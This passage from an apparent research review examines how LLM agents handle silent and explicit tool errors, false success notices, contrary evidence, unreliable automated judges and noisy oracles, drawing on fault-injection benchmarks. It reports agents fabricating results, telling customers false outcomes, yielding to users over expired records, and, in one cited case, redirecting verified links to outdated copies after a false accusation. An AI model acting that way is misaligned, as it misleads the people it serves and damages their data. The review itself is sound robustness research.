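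The researchers therefore also counted how often agents repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 such runs (91 per cent), the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8 per cent of those runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues infer that the agents accepted the bad data in all 554 runs. That goes too far, because an agent can distrust a table and read the same figures from another file without repeating the call. Most of these runs did not end in fabrication, and some of the agents must have found the right answer by another route. The payload test is much stronger evidence of silent ingestion than the retry counts are.

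*PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with large collections of tools, measures more directly how often a false value enters later work. It records whether an agent passes a failed tool's output to another tool. Agents did this in 42.2 per cent of the follow-ups after silent failures (55.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 75.5 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B), but never after explicit failures. After explicit failures, they sometimes still looked for tools that could process the missing output, so an error message didn't always make them change their plan.

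### Explicit errors and replanning

An agent that recognises an error still has to find a way around it. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Tools Fail* with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task is a graph in which some tools need the results of others. For example, one tool looks up a share price in dollars, another converts it to euros, and a third sends the result by email. Some tasks require every tool, while others let the agent replace a broken tool, or a whole group of tools, with an equivalent.

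Because the researchers generated the graph before they wrote the user's request, they could list every valid route to the goal. They ran each task without an error and in four faulty versions, in which the error was either explicit or silent and affected either the first call only or every call. Where several tools could do the same job, they put the error in whichever one the agent called first, so the agent couldn't avoid it by luck.

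| Tasks completed | No error | Explicit, first call | Explicit, every call | Silent, first call | Silent, every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 22.8% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 42.0% | 42.3% | 18.8% | 3.3% | 2.3% |

A silent error on the first call was nearly as destructive as a permanent one, even though it is in principle the easiest kind to repair, because a second call returns the right result. The agents had no error message to prompt another call. The graphs probably add to the damage, since even the shortest tasks average more than five calls, and a wrong value near the start of a chain can corrupt everything that depends on it.

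Zhu and colleagues also calculated a *recovery rate*, the share of runs with a triggered error in which the agent retried successfully, took another valid route, or stopped when no route was left. With a prompt that warned of tool failures, the average rate over nine models was 81.4 per cent when an explicit error occurred only on the first call, and 38.1 per cent when it was permanent and the agent had to replan. For silent errors, the rates were about 28 and 18 per cent. The agents did best on tasks where each broken tool had a direct substitute, and worse when there was no substitute or when the alternatives formed a more complicated network.

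Their third measure, *recovery cost*, is meant to capture wasted tool calls. For a run in which the error fired, it is

1 − *S* × *c*\* / max(*c*, *c*\*)

where *c* is the number of calls the agent made from the first faulty response onwards, *c*\* is the smallest number that would have sufficed, and *S* is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. An agent that needed four calls and made eight has a cost of 0.5. But any failed run has a cost of 1, however few calls the agent made. An agent that believes a false price and goes straight on to send the email has wasted no calls at all, and it gets the worst possible score. Zhu and colleagues found costs above 70 per cent for permanent silent errors and took this as a sign of many unnecessary calls. With so few completed tasks, the costs would have been high even if the agents had made none.

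They also report that, for each tenfold increase in model size, task completion without errors rose by 17.9 points and recovery by only 4.9. The fit is based on six open-weight models from several developers, and these models differ in many ways besides size, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of scale.

Gupta's results look far more encouraging. In 80 runs for each kind of error, agents completed 98.8 per cent of tasks when tools timed out, 97.5 per cent when they returned partial responses, 96.3 per cent with a mixture of errors, and 93.8 per cent when tools rejected requests because there were too many. Gupta concludes that rejected requests do the most harm, but the totals range only from 75 to 79 completed tasks out of 80, and these differences are too small to rank the errors.

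The scores were also high in good part because errors seldom occurred. At the intensity used in this test, the published settings give each tool call a 17.5 per cent chance of failure, and tasks took between two and five calls on average. If the failures were independent, between a third and two thirds of the runs would have had no error. The probability that the error fires, one of the four steps, was therefore around one half, whereas Zhu and colleagues tried to bring it close to one. Gupta also graded only the final state of the simulated system, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed seat, so a missing row in a list of flights would affect the score only if it led the agent to book the wrong flight.

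### Errors passed between agents

Many systems divide a task among several agents, so a false result can pass from one agent to another. Each agent that receives it has a chance to correct it. If three more agents handled the invoice and each had an independent 25 per cent chance of correcting the error, it would survive in 42 per cent of cases (0.75³). But these chances probably aren't independent. If the first agent passes on only the total of $1,185.60, later agents can't check it against the hours and the rate, and if they all run on the same model, they may well miss the same things.

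Tan, Sun and colleagues built AgentChaos, the fault-injection package described earlier, and used it to test five agent systems, four of which use several agents. The software-engineering conference ASE accepted their paper for 2026. The table gives the percentage-point drop in the share of programming problems the systems solved on the HumanEval benchmark, averaged over the different errors.

| System | How the agents work together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
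|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | In a fixed sequence | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | By debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | In conversation | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | By repeated revision | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

In the AgentChaos table, EvoMAC ranks best with Claude and second worst with the other three models, which contradicts the project page's claim that the systems rank in the same order with all four. Only MapCoder's position is stable, but its losses are so much greater than the other systems' that how the agents pass on their work still mattered more than which of these models they used. A fixed sequence gives later agents little opportunity to send damaged work back. When the error recurred at every call, the differences between the designs disappeared, presumably because the agents had no undamaged work left to use.

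In AgentChaos, the most harmful single error was a truncated response. Systems tended to detect server errors and timeouts and try again, but they continued with the truncated text. Kaynar and colleagues found something similar with truncated tables. However, AgentChaos alters the model's responses rather than the tools' results, so it measures how a system copes with damage to its own agents' output.

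In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) also inject errors into multi-agent systems by changing an agent's prompt, rewriting its response, or interfering with the delivery of messages. The errors include faulty reasoning by one agent and failures of coordination between agents. A rewritten message can imitate an agent that has accepted a tool's wrong result and tells another agent that the product is 988. This kind of experiment can show how an error spreads once an agent has accepted it, but not whether the agent would have accepted it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) likewise separates errors in model responses, as in AgentChaos, from errors in communication.

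AutoInject, from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), adds errors to an agent's messages. One setting controls the share of messages to corrupt, and another controls the share of lines or sentences to corrupt within each. By default, it corrupts a fifth of every message from the faulty agent. Experimenters can use the two settings to compare an agent that makes a few errors in every message with one that makes many errors in occasional messages.

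The largest figures on message errors are second-hand, from an experiment with 29,000 executions cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Groups of agents without a hierarchy still completed 53 per cent of tasks, while agents that worked in sequence or under a manager completed about 3 per cent. The reported explanation is that the groups without a hierarchy had another path by which the original evidence could reach the agents that needed it. This fits MapCoder's poor results and suggests that an extra agent helps mainly when it has its own access to the facts.

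In multi-agent systems, agents often repair their own naturally arising errors. *MASIF* (2026) classifies local errors in the records of multi-agent runs. Failed tool use was the most common type, at 24.5 per cent. Of all the errors, the agent that made them corrected 20.3 per cent and worked around another 14.3 per cent. Other agents repaired some of the rest. In one run where no agent repaired the error, a browser returned geographically inconsistent claims, and the agent based its later reasoning on them without comment.

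### Why the percentages don't form a ranking

Even for a single agent, the "propagation rate" depends on which runs go into the denominator, so these results don't establish that Gupta's agents are the most reliable and those of Zhu and colleagues the least. In the invented example, the 399 runs that ended with a wrong invoice are 40 per cent of all runs, 42 per cent of those in which the error fired, 53 per cent of those in which the agent accepted the number, and 75 per cent of those in which it used the number.

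The published figures differ in this way and in several others.

| Study | What the researchers altered | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues | Tool results, files and server responses | 17.3% fabricated | Share of all runs with an assigned error |
| Gurram | The argument of the first tool call | 22.0 points | Rise in wrong answers over clean runs |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tool results | About 18% recovered from permanent silent errors | Share of runs in which the error fired |
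| Gupta | Tool results | 93.8% to 98.8% completed | Share of all runs, many without an error |
| *PlanBench-XL* | Tool results | 42.2% of false values reused | Share of follow-ups to silent failures |
| AgentChaos | Model responses | 15.4 to 49.3 points | Fall in problems solved, averaged over errors |

The studies also disagree about what counts as success. If an agent replies that it couldn't obtain the figure, Kaynar and colleagues would record an honest failure, while Gurram would count the answer as wrong. Gupta would fail the run because the booking or order is missing. In ToolMaze, the reply counts as a success only if the task had no other route. A model could therefore rank first in one study and last in another with the same cautious behavior.

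A drop in performance is no easier to compare than a success rate, because it depends on the starting point. The AgentChaos page reports a loss of only 0.87 points for a single agent with tools on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks. The agent may be very robust, or it may have solved so few of the tasks to begin with that its score could not fall far.

Even two scores from the same benchmark may not be comparable. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, ToolMaze's software ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the history, so the other calls later appeared to the model as if they had run. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reused the benchmark, changed the software to cut off each stored reply after its first call, and repeated every affected run. A model that often writes several calls at once could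 score differently before and after that change, even with the same tasks and injected errors.

Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems because the tasks, software and grading stay the same. These comparisons agree fairly well about which errors mislead agents. Agents fabricated more after partial data than after a refusal, recovered fewer tasks after silent errors than after explicit ones, and reused false values but not error messages. Truncated responses also did more harm than server errors. Only Gupta found the opposite pattern, with more failures after rejected requests than after partial responses, a difference of three runs out of 80.

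## What models do when contrary evidence is available

Suppose an airline's AI agent receives a false success notice for a blocked flight change, as in the example described earlier, and tells the customer that the flight has been moved. How bad this mistake is depends on what the agent had seen by then. It may have read the unchanged reservation and ignored it, checked it only after answering, or never checked it.

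An overall adoption rate groups all these agents together, although they need different remedies. A reminder to check the record may be enough for an agent that never does, but it won't help one that reads the record and disregards it. For agents that answer questions from documents, *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) similarly distinguishes those that skip reading the evidence from those that read at least some of the right evidence and still answer wrongly.

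### When a record refutes a false result

He and colleagues built SSCBench to tell these cases apart. They first defined *counterevidence* as information visible to the model that is enough to contradict the injected falsehood. They set five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | In the airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative as the false result | The airline's stored reservation |
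| Entity | It concerns the same person or thing | The same customer's booking |
| Scope | It concerns the same request or point in time | A reading taken after the blocked change, with no other change in between |
| Independence | The experimenter has not altered it to match the falsehood | The lookup tool still returns the true record |
| Sufficiency | Together with what the agent knows about the task and tools, it contradicts the falsehood | The old flight is still listed |

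A record can be about the right subject without contradicting an error. For instance, an agent can use a shop's product record to detect a swapped item option only after matching the record to the item the customer ordered. A difference between the price on an order and the current catalogue price isn't evidence of an error, because the two don't have to agree.

The researchers then compared two moments in each run. Let *e* be the step at which the last necessary piece of counterevidence reaches the model, and *u* the step at which the agent first uses the disputed fact after receiving the false result. The counterevidence is

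- early if *e* < *u*
- late if *u* < *e* < ∞
- absent if *e* = ∞

The first use can be correct or incorrect, so *u* is defined even for agents that never adopt the falsehood. Looking the fact up to check it doesn't count as a use. He and colleagues admitted a case only after finding a permitted series of tool calls that would bring the counterevidence to the agent in time. "Absent" therefore means the agent could have fetched the counterevidence but didn't.

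### The flight change that never happened

SSCBench uses the retail and airline environments of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. It has 30 cases for each of the four error operators described earlier: the false return date, false payment category, swapped item option and suppressed booking change. Five agent configurations faced these errors only on tasks they had first solved without them. Three repeated their cases, which brought the total to 1,191 runs, but the main results come from the first run of each case.

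For the suppressed booking changes, there were 141 such runs. The agents differed enormously in when they saw the unchanged reservation.

| Agent's model | Runs | Before first use | After first use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
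| All | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |

The agent adopted the falsehood in 101 of the 141 runs, or 72 per cent. It saw the counterevidence before first use in only 17 of those 101 runs, afterwards in 27 and never in 57. Comparing these numbers with the bottom row of the table shows that every agent without early evidence adopted the falsehood, which is unsurprising because it had only a success notice to go on. Of the 57 runs with early evidence, the agent adopted the falsehood in 17, or 30 per cent. The 72 per cent figure therefore overstates the rate at which agents disregard a refutation by a factor of more than two.

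Even the 30 per cent figure mostly reflects one model, DeepSeek Flash. GPT-5.6 Luna re-read the reservation every time and adopted the falsehood once, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 together had only three runs with early evidence. DeepSeek Flash must therefore account for at least 13 of the 17 adoptions, in 25 runs where it had already seen that the booking was unchanged. The experiment provides considerable evidence about how Luna and DeepSeek Flash treat a refutation, but almost none about the other three models.

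He and colleagues point out that these comparisons by arrival time are descriptive, not causal. The agents chose when to read the reservation, and a model that re-reads records without being asked may be more careful in other ways too. We therefore can't infer that Claude Sonnet 5 would adopt the falsehood 30 per cent of the time if it had to read the reservation first. The timing can also vary for the same model. In the three configurations with repeated cases, it changed between early, late and absent from one repetition to the next in 11 of 89 combinations of case and model.

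To change the timing, the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to re-read the reservation, then compared 115 runs without the cue to matching runs with it.

| | With the cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent re-read the reservation | 61 | 18 |
| Counterevidence arrived before first use | 54 | 0 |
| Agent adopted the falsehood | 76 | 115 |

This is much better evidence that the interface matters, because the experimenters chose which runs had the cue. Without the cue, every agent told the customer something false or acted on false information, and the 18 that still looked did so too late. The result doesn't prove that the timing of the evidence explains the whole effect, since a prompt to re-read a record may also make an agent more suspicious in general.

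In another paired test, He and colleagues kept the false result but changed the authoritative record to agree with it, so that nothing contradicted the error. Agents then adopted the suppressed booking changes in all 56 runs, up from 47, and the swapped item options in all 25 runs, up from 22. The contradiction had thus stopped the error in only 9 of the booking runs and 3 of the item runs. Both comparisons include agents that never looked at the record, so they understate how much a contradiction helps once an agent has read it.

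### Contradictions in plain sight

For two of the operators, the counterevidence came in the same tool result as the falsehood, so every agent received both. All 149 runs adopted the false return date, which came with the true outbound date, and 89 of 150 runs adopted the false payment category, which came with the true payment identifier. For the swapped item options, agents did not always have the product record in time. They adopted the swapped options in 15 of 25 cases when the evidence came early and in 32 of 33 when it came late.

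The study's worst result was on return dates, where the contrary evidence was indirect. The unchanged reservation explicitly lists the old flight, but to catch a false return date, an agent has to compare two dates that both look normal, and nothing in the task prompts it to. The cases differ in other ways too, but agents seem better at using evidence that states the correct fact than evidence they have to infer it from.

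In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) studied what a model is inclined to do immediately after a false result. They replayed the correct calls for 53 tasks in a simulated shop, altering one order record each time. The replay gave the model the same history in every condition, so its own choices could not determine what evidence it had. Depending on the condition, they replaced the record with an error message, gave it a false order status (such as one that permits a different set of changes), or gave it a payment identifier that didn't belong to the customer. They then computed the probabilities that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, assigned to its 17 possible next actions.

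The error message usually made the model more cautious. It changed the most likely next action in 28 cases, and in 16 of them the new action was to call a tool that reads the current records again. The false status changed the most likely action in 15 cases, never to a tool that rereads records and in 9 cases to one that alters them. A false result can therefore push a model straight towards an action that needs undoing later.

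Xu and colleagues also measured how surprising the altered text was to the model. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, the average surprise in a context *c* is

*S*(*x* | *c*) = −(1/*n*) log *P*(*x* | *c*)

The researchers subtracted each record's surprise given only the tool's specification from its surprise given the whole conversation. The difference was negative for all 53 true records, because the conversation made them less surprising. A contradiction should raise the difference, and false payment identifiers did so in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct identifier had already appeared, and in none of the 6 where it hadn't. But the false identifiers never changed the model's most likely next action. This resembles the earlier finding that a model's activations can distinguish false results from true ones even when the model goes on to accept the false ones. The test is incomplete because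 a wrong identifier would cause harm through the details of a payment call, and the researchers measured only which tool the model would choose. They also tested only one small model in one domain.

Agents mishandle visible contradictions from other sources too. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks with a simulated user. In the retail tasks, the user gives an email address that matches a customer's profile and a name that doesn't, and the agent has to clear up the mismatch before it reveals or changes anything. In the personal-assistant tasks, the records contain an expired entry and a current one for the same contact, and the user asks for the expired one. The third group of tasks concerns false claims by the user that conflict with the model's own knowledge. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent recognised the conflict and did no harm,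 as verified by human reviewers.

| Model | False factual claim | Mismatched identity | Expired record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 40.9% | 50.5% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% | 50.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1% | 73.1% | 56.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 38.0% | 46.2% | 33.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.5% | 11.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 50.7% | 19.4% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.3% | 65.2% | 69.9% |
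| GLM-5.2 | 53.5% | 62.0% | 65.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.6% | 38.0% | 67.1% |

No model reliably handled all three kinds of conflict: expired records, false claims and mismatched identities. Success with one kind did not reliably predict success with another. Gemini 3 Flash did best with expired records and worst with false claims. The failures on mismatched identities are perhaps the most worrying, because the agents had a written shop policy instructing them to require consistent details. Lyu and colleagues report that agents missed an obviously unrelated name as often as a similar one. Because every task contains a conflict, the benchmark cannot measure how often agents report one that isn't there.

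Some agents recognised the conflict but later gave way to the user. In one task, the records marked a phone number as "Not in Use", and the agent correctly concluded that it had expired. The simulated user kept insisting on that number, and agents including GPT-5.1 eventually used it. Lyu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

### Preventing, revising and repairing

An agent can respond well to counterevidence at three points, and He and colleagues recommend measuring them separately. *Prevention* means the agent never relies on the falsehood. *Revision* means it relies on the falsehood but later stops treating it as true. *Repair* means it undoes what it did while relying on the falsehood. An agent that tells a customer "I'm sorry, your flight has not been moved after all" has revised its belief, but the customer still has the wrong flight.

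In the airline cases, agents usually revised their claims when the evidence came late. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the unchanged reservation only after relying on the success notice, it had stopped endorsing the falsehood by the end. Of the 17 agents that saw the reservation first and relied on the notice anyway, 14 still endorsed the falsehood at the end. Those 17 had already disregarded the evidence once, so this group consists of the least responsive runs. Agents also revised much less often after late evidence about swapped item options, where 20 of 32 still held to the false option.

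An agent that has changed nothing outside the conversation may only need to revise its belief. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gave question-answering agents misleading search results at first and correct ones later, which restored much of the lost performance. Actions are harder to undo. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), an orchestrator (an agent that distributes work to other agents) sometimes changed its assignments after contrary evidence arrived. The risk still spread in 13.4 per cent of tasks when it made the change before the first action, and in 56.5 per cent when it made the change afterwards.

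Revision can also make things worse, because an accusation of error may be false. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes an agent that moved six current data files into an archive and correctly set up links to them. The agent then read an accusation, in notes left for it, that it had approved wrong links in the past. It checked the files and confirmed that its links were right, but still redirected them to outdated copies and called this the safe response. Under SSCBench's conditions, the notes did not count as a refutation, because the files were a more authoritative source.

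Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence on revision in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, because they controlled what the agent had seen. They saved 319 states of a planning task, each after an agent had entered a wrong value, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. They then measured the share of the next few entries that were correct at the end.

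| Change to the agent's history | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A note with no information about the task | 51% |
| A true note that identifies the wrong entry and gives the right value | 66% |
| The wrong entry rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The true note raised the score by 15 points, but it contained the answer. In a separate set of runs, a note with only the correct value produced most of that gain, and a note that identified the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect. Knowing that something is wrong may therefore not help an agent much if it can't easily find out what is right. In the condition in the last row of the table, the correct value was also visible, but the effect was harmful. The agent's history marked the work as done while the wrong entry was still in place.

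Pakhomov and colleagues also created false success notices in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. After an agent had written something to a database, they either kept the change or undid it. In both cases, they showed the next model either a success message or a failure message. When the change had been undone, models completed 28 per cent of tasks after a success message, compared with 45 per cent after a failure message. When the change was still in place, they completed 49 per cent after a success message and 38 per cent after a failure message. Because the researchers set both the message and the state of the database, the 17-point drop is an effect of the false notice rather than of a careless agent's habit of skipping checks. However, the failure message explicitly said that no data had changed, so the two messages differed in informativeness as well as truth.

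A false failure message can lead a model to repeat an action that has already succeeded. In the AppWorld tasks where the original action had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51 per cent of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4 per cent after a true success message. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes the same hazard for tools that complete an action and then time out. The agent retries the action as though it had failed and creates a duplicate.

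Software rarely gives agents a way to repair such damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found some mechanism for undoing errors in only 27 of 435 works. Those 27 include systems that only restore the agent's own memory, which does not cancel a payment that has already gone out. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined 38 programs for running agents and found none with built-in actions to reverse what an agent had done to an outside system.

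Agents also fail to act on contrary evidence when nobody injected the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those 68 no agent acted on it. Agents tried to recover in 34 runs, but none fully removed the error. Typically they changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief. A language model classified the runs, and no human checked its consistency. The sample also leaves out every run in which an agent noticed the evidence and saved the task, so the figures don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general.

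### Why automated judges miscount

Finding out when an agent first relied on a falsehood requires reading the transcript. Three human reviewers read the transcripts of 120 SSCBench runs and agreed almost perfectly on whether the agent had adopted the error, with a kappa of 0.97. He et al. then tested whether software could do the same review, using those 120 runs and 40 clean ones.

| Method | Adoptions found | Flagged although the agent did not adopt the error | Clean runs flagged | First reliance located exactly |
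|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the transcript, tool descriptions and policy | 56% | 15 of 22 | 3 of 39 | 34% |
| The same, told what the error was and what would refute it | 83% | 16 of 20 | 5 of 32 | 49% |
| AgentRx, a failure-diagnosis system, with added details of the error | 82% | 16 of 30 | 8 of 39 | 51% |
| Rules derived from correct database states | 84% | 29 of 32 | 0 of 40 | 0% |

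(The denominators vary because some methods gave no verdict on some runs.)

The third column shows where the judges confused the presence of an error with the agent's reliance on it. A transcript with an injected error looks abnormal even when the agent handled the error properly, and the judges reacted to the abnormality. The rules are the clearest example, because they detect that a record is wrong but not whether the agent believed it. They never flagged a clean run, yet they flagged nearly every run in which an error was present and the agent had not relied on it.

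The usual summary score conceals this. *F1* combines precision *P*, the share of flagged runs that are real adoptions, with recall *R*, the share of adoptions found:

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The informed language model and AgentRx both scored 0.82, lower than a judge that answered "adopted" every time. Agents adopted the error in 88 of the 120 runs, so that judge would have a precision of 73 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 0.85. None of the methods tested on all 120 runs scored higher.

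AgentRx also missed far more adoptions when there was no counterevidence. It found only 9 per cent of these, compared with 93 per cent when counterevidence came early and 90 per cent when it came late. Without a contradiction in the transcript, it had little to detect. In the airline cases, 57 of the 101 adoptions had no counterevidence, so an automated count could have missed most of them and made agents that never check look the safest.

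Comparing a judge's verdicts with clean runs is necessary, but it won't reveal whether the judge confuses receiving a false result with relying on it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faulty steps into correct customer-service transcripts and paired each with its clean original. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the clean originals just as often, so it had not detected the faults. When it saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. This is a strong result for finding faults, but the agent itself always commits the fault in Mohammadi's transcripts. To show that a judge can recognise reliance, the test also needs runs in which the agent received a false result and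 rejected it.

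## Oracles that give false answers

The judges that wrongly flagged agents were oracles that sometimes gave false yes-or-no answers. These errors are easier to analyse than those in a falsified document, because a false answer can only be the opposite of the true one. An experimenter can calculate how informative a simulated oracle's answers are from the flip rate alone.

### What one answer reveals

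Suppose an oracle checks invoices. Let *r* be the true answer, 1 for a correct invoice and 0 for a wrong one, and let *e* be the flip rate. The oracle then reports 1 for a correct invoice with probability 1 − *e*, and for a wrong one with probability *e*. The expected report is

(1 − *e*)*r* + *e*(1 − *r*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*r*

The factor 1 − 2*e* is the difference between the expected reports for a correct and a wrong invoice. At *e* = 0.1 the difference is 0.8, and at *e* = 0.3 it is 0.4. At *e* = 0.5 it is zero. The oracle then passes half of the correct invoices and half of the wrong ones, so its reports don't help tell them apart.

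At *e* = 1 the gap is −1 and the oracle is always wrong. A user can recover the truth by reversing every answer, but only if they know that the oracle is wrong every time. A user who thinks *e* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 learns nothing from a "pass".

A known flip rate also lets the user correct a total. If an oracle with *e* = 0.1 passes 740 of 1,000 invoices, the best estimate of the correct share is (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8, or 80 per cent. The estimate doesn't identify the 20 wrong invoices among the 740, or the 80 correct ones that the oracle rejected. The correction also magnifies sampling error. At *e* = 0.45, the user divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point becomes ten.

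Most real oracles don't make both kinds of mistake equally often. With a false-positive rate *f*₊ (wrong invoices passed) and a false-negative rate *f*₋ (correct invoices rejected), the expected report is

*f*₊ + (1 − *f*₊ − *f*₋)*r*

The factor in brackets is called *Youden's index*, or *J*, and it equals 1 − 2*e* when both rates are *e*. An oracle that passes everything has a *J* of zero, even though its answers would be correct for 80 per cent of these invoices.

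*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of unreliable verifiers. In one study it cites, a rule-based checker of mathematics answers rejected 10.4 per cent of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a *J* of about 0.90. Such checkers can fail to recognise that 0.5 equals 1/2. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, for a *J* of about 0.50.

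### Asking more than once

If the oracle's errors are independent, a user can ask three times and take the majority. The majority is wrong when two or three of the answers are wrong, so at *e* = 0.1 its error rate is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Five answers would bring the error rate below 0.01. Voting only helps if the oracle is right more than half the time. At *e* = 0.5 the majority is also wrong half the time, and at *e* = 0.9 voting over three answers raises the error rate to 0.972.

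None of this works if the oracle always gives the same wrong answer to the same question, as with the persistent tool errors described earlier. Asking three times then gives no more information than asking once, so the error rate stays at 0.1.

Different oracles may also make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading language-model judges were so strongly correlated that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

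### Simulated experts in ontology matching

An imperfect oracle can still be useful if it replaces something worse. Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, using ontologies, which are structured vocabularies such as a catalogue of body parts. A program called LogMap looks for terms in two ontologies that mean the same thing, such as "alveolus epithelium" in a mouse ontology and "Alveolar_Epithelium" in a human one. It can send uncertain pairs to an oracle.

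The researchers simulated experts who knew the reference answers but gave wrong replies at random, with error rates from 0 to 30 per cent. They compared these simulated experts with language models on nine biomedical matching tasks. Even with the expert that had a 30 per cent error rate, LogMap matched terms better than it did without an oracle.

LogMap consults the oracle only about pairs it judges badly itself. Across the nine tasks, its own decisions on these pairs had an average *J* of 0.09, while an expert with a flip rate of 0.3 has a *J* of 0.4. Without the oracle, LogMap accepted all 259 uncertain pairs in the mouse and human task, and 94 of them were wrong.

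The best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced results similar to those of the simulated expert with 20 per cent errors. The formula predicts this, since the model's average *J* was 0.55 and the expert's was 0.6. The gain for the whole task was small because LogMap decides most pairs without help. LogMap's average F1 score rose from 0.737 to 0.749, although the score fell slightly on two of the nine tasks.

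The simulated experts are useful for comparison but are a poor model of how language models err. On the uncertain mouse and human pairs, Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted 99 per cent of the correct matches and 68 per cent of the wrong ones, a pattern that no single flip rate can describe. Lushnei and colleagues also concede that a real expert's errors aren't evenly distributed.

Asking the same model again would probably not have helped. The researchers ran two of the Gemini models four times, and *J* varied with a standard deviation of only 0.001 to 0.005. If the models had made new random errors each time, *J* would have varied by roughly 0.01 or more, even on the largest task, so most of the wrong answers must have been the same in every run.

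### What one wrong answer costs

LogMap's questions are mostly separate, but in other applications one answer can settle several questions. If records A and B describe the same paper, and so do B and C, then A and C must match too, so a program can skip the third question. This is called *constraint pruning*, and it means that a single wrong answer can also lead the program to draw wrong conclusions about pairs it never asked about.

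*How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) gives an example with three citations, A, B and C, of the same paper. The oracle correctly matches A with B but wrongly reports that B and C refer to different papers. The program then infers that A and C refer to different papers too, so one false answer produces two wrong facts. The result is logically consistent, so a consistency check would not reveal the error.

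The order of the questions matters. If the program had asked about A and B and then A and C, it would have correctly inferred the answer for B and C and never asked that question, which the oracle gets wrong. That question would come last in a third of all orders, causing no wrong facts, but in the other two thirds it causes two. The average is 4/3 wrong facts, compared with exactly 1 for a program that asks every question and infers nothing.

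For simpler rules, the average number of wrong facts is exactly 1 with pruning too. For example, suppose a program has to find out whether a cat is a spaniel, a dog or a canine, and the oracle would wrongly answer yes to "spaniel" but is right about the other two. If the program asks about the spaniel first, it infers that the cat is also a dog and a canine, so it has three wrong facts. If it asks either of the other questions first, the correct "no" rules out a spaniel, and the program skips the bad question. In a random order, the spaniel question comes first one time in three, so the average is 3 × 1/3 = 1.

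Gui and Shen prove this in general. If a wrong answer would change *k* facts, the program accepts it only when that question comes before the *k* − 1 others, which happens with probability 1/*k*. Its average cost is therefore *k* × 1/*k* = 1. For *n* facts, none of which the rules settle in advance, and a small error rate ε, the expected number of wrong facts is

ε*n* + terms of order ε²

To first order, this is the same as without pruning. The theorem assumes that each rule links at most two facts, that the order is random and unrelated to the errors, and that the errors are independent and equally likely. The program also never revises an answer it has accepted.

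The terms of order ε² can be large. For 100 facts and an error rate of 1 per cent, the first term gives one wrong fact, but the bound Gui and Shen prove is about 50. An average of 1 also doesn't show that some runs have no damage and others have a lot. An unlucky fixed order, such as always asking about the most specific category first, removes the protection altogether.

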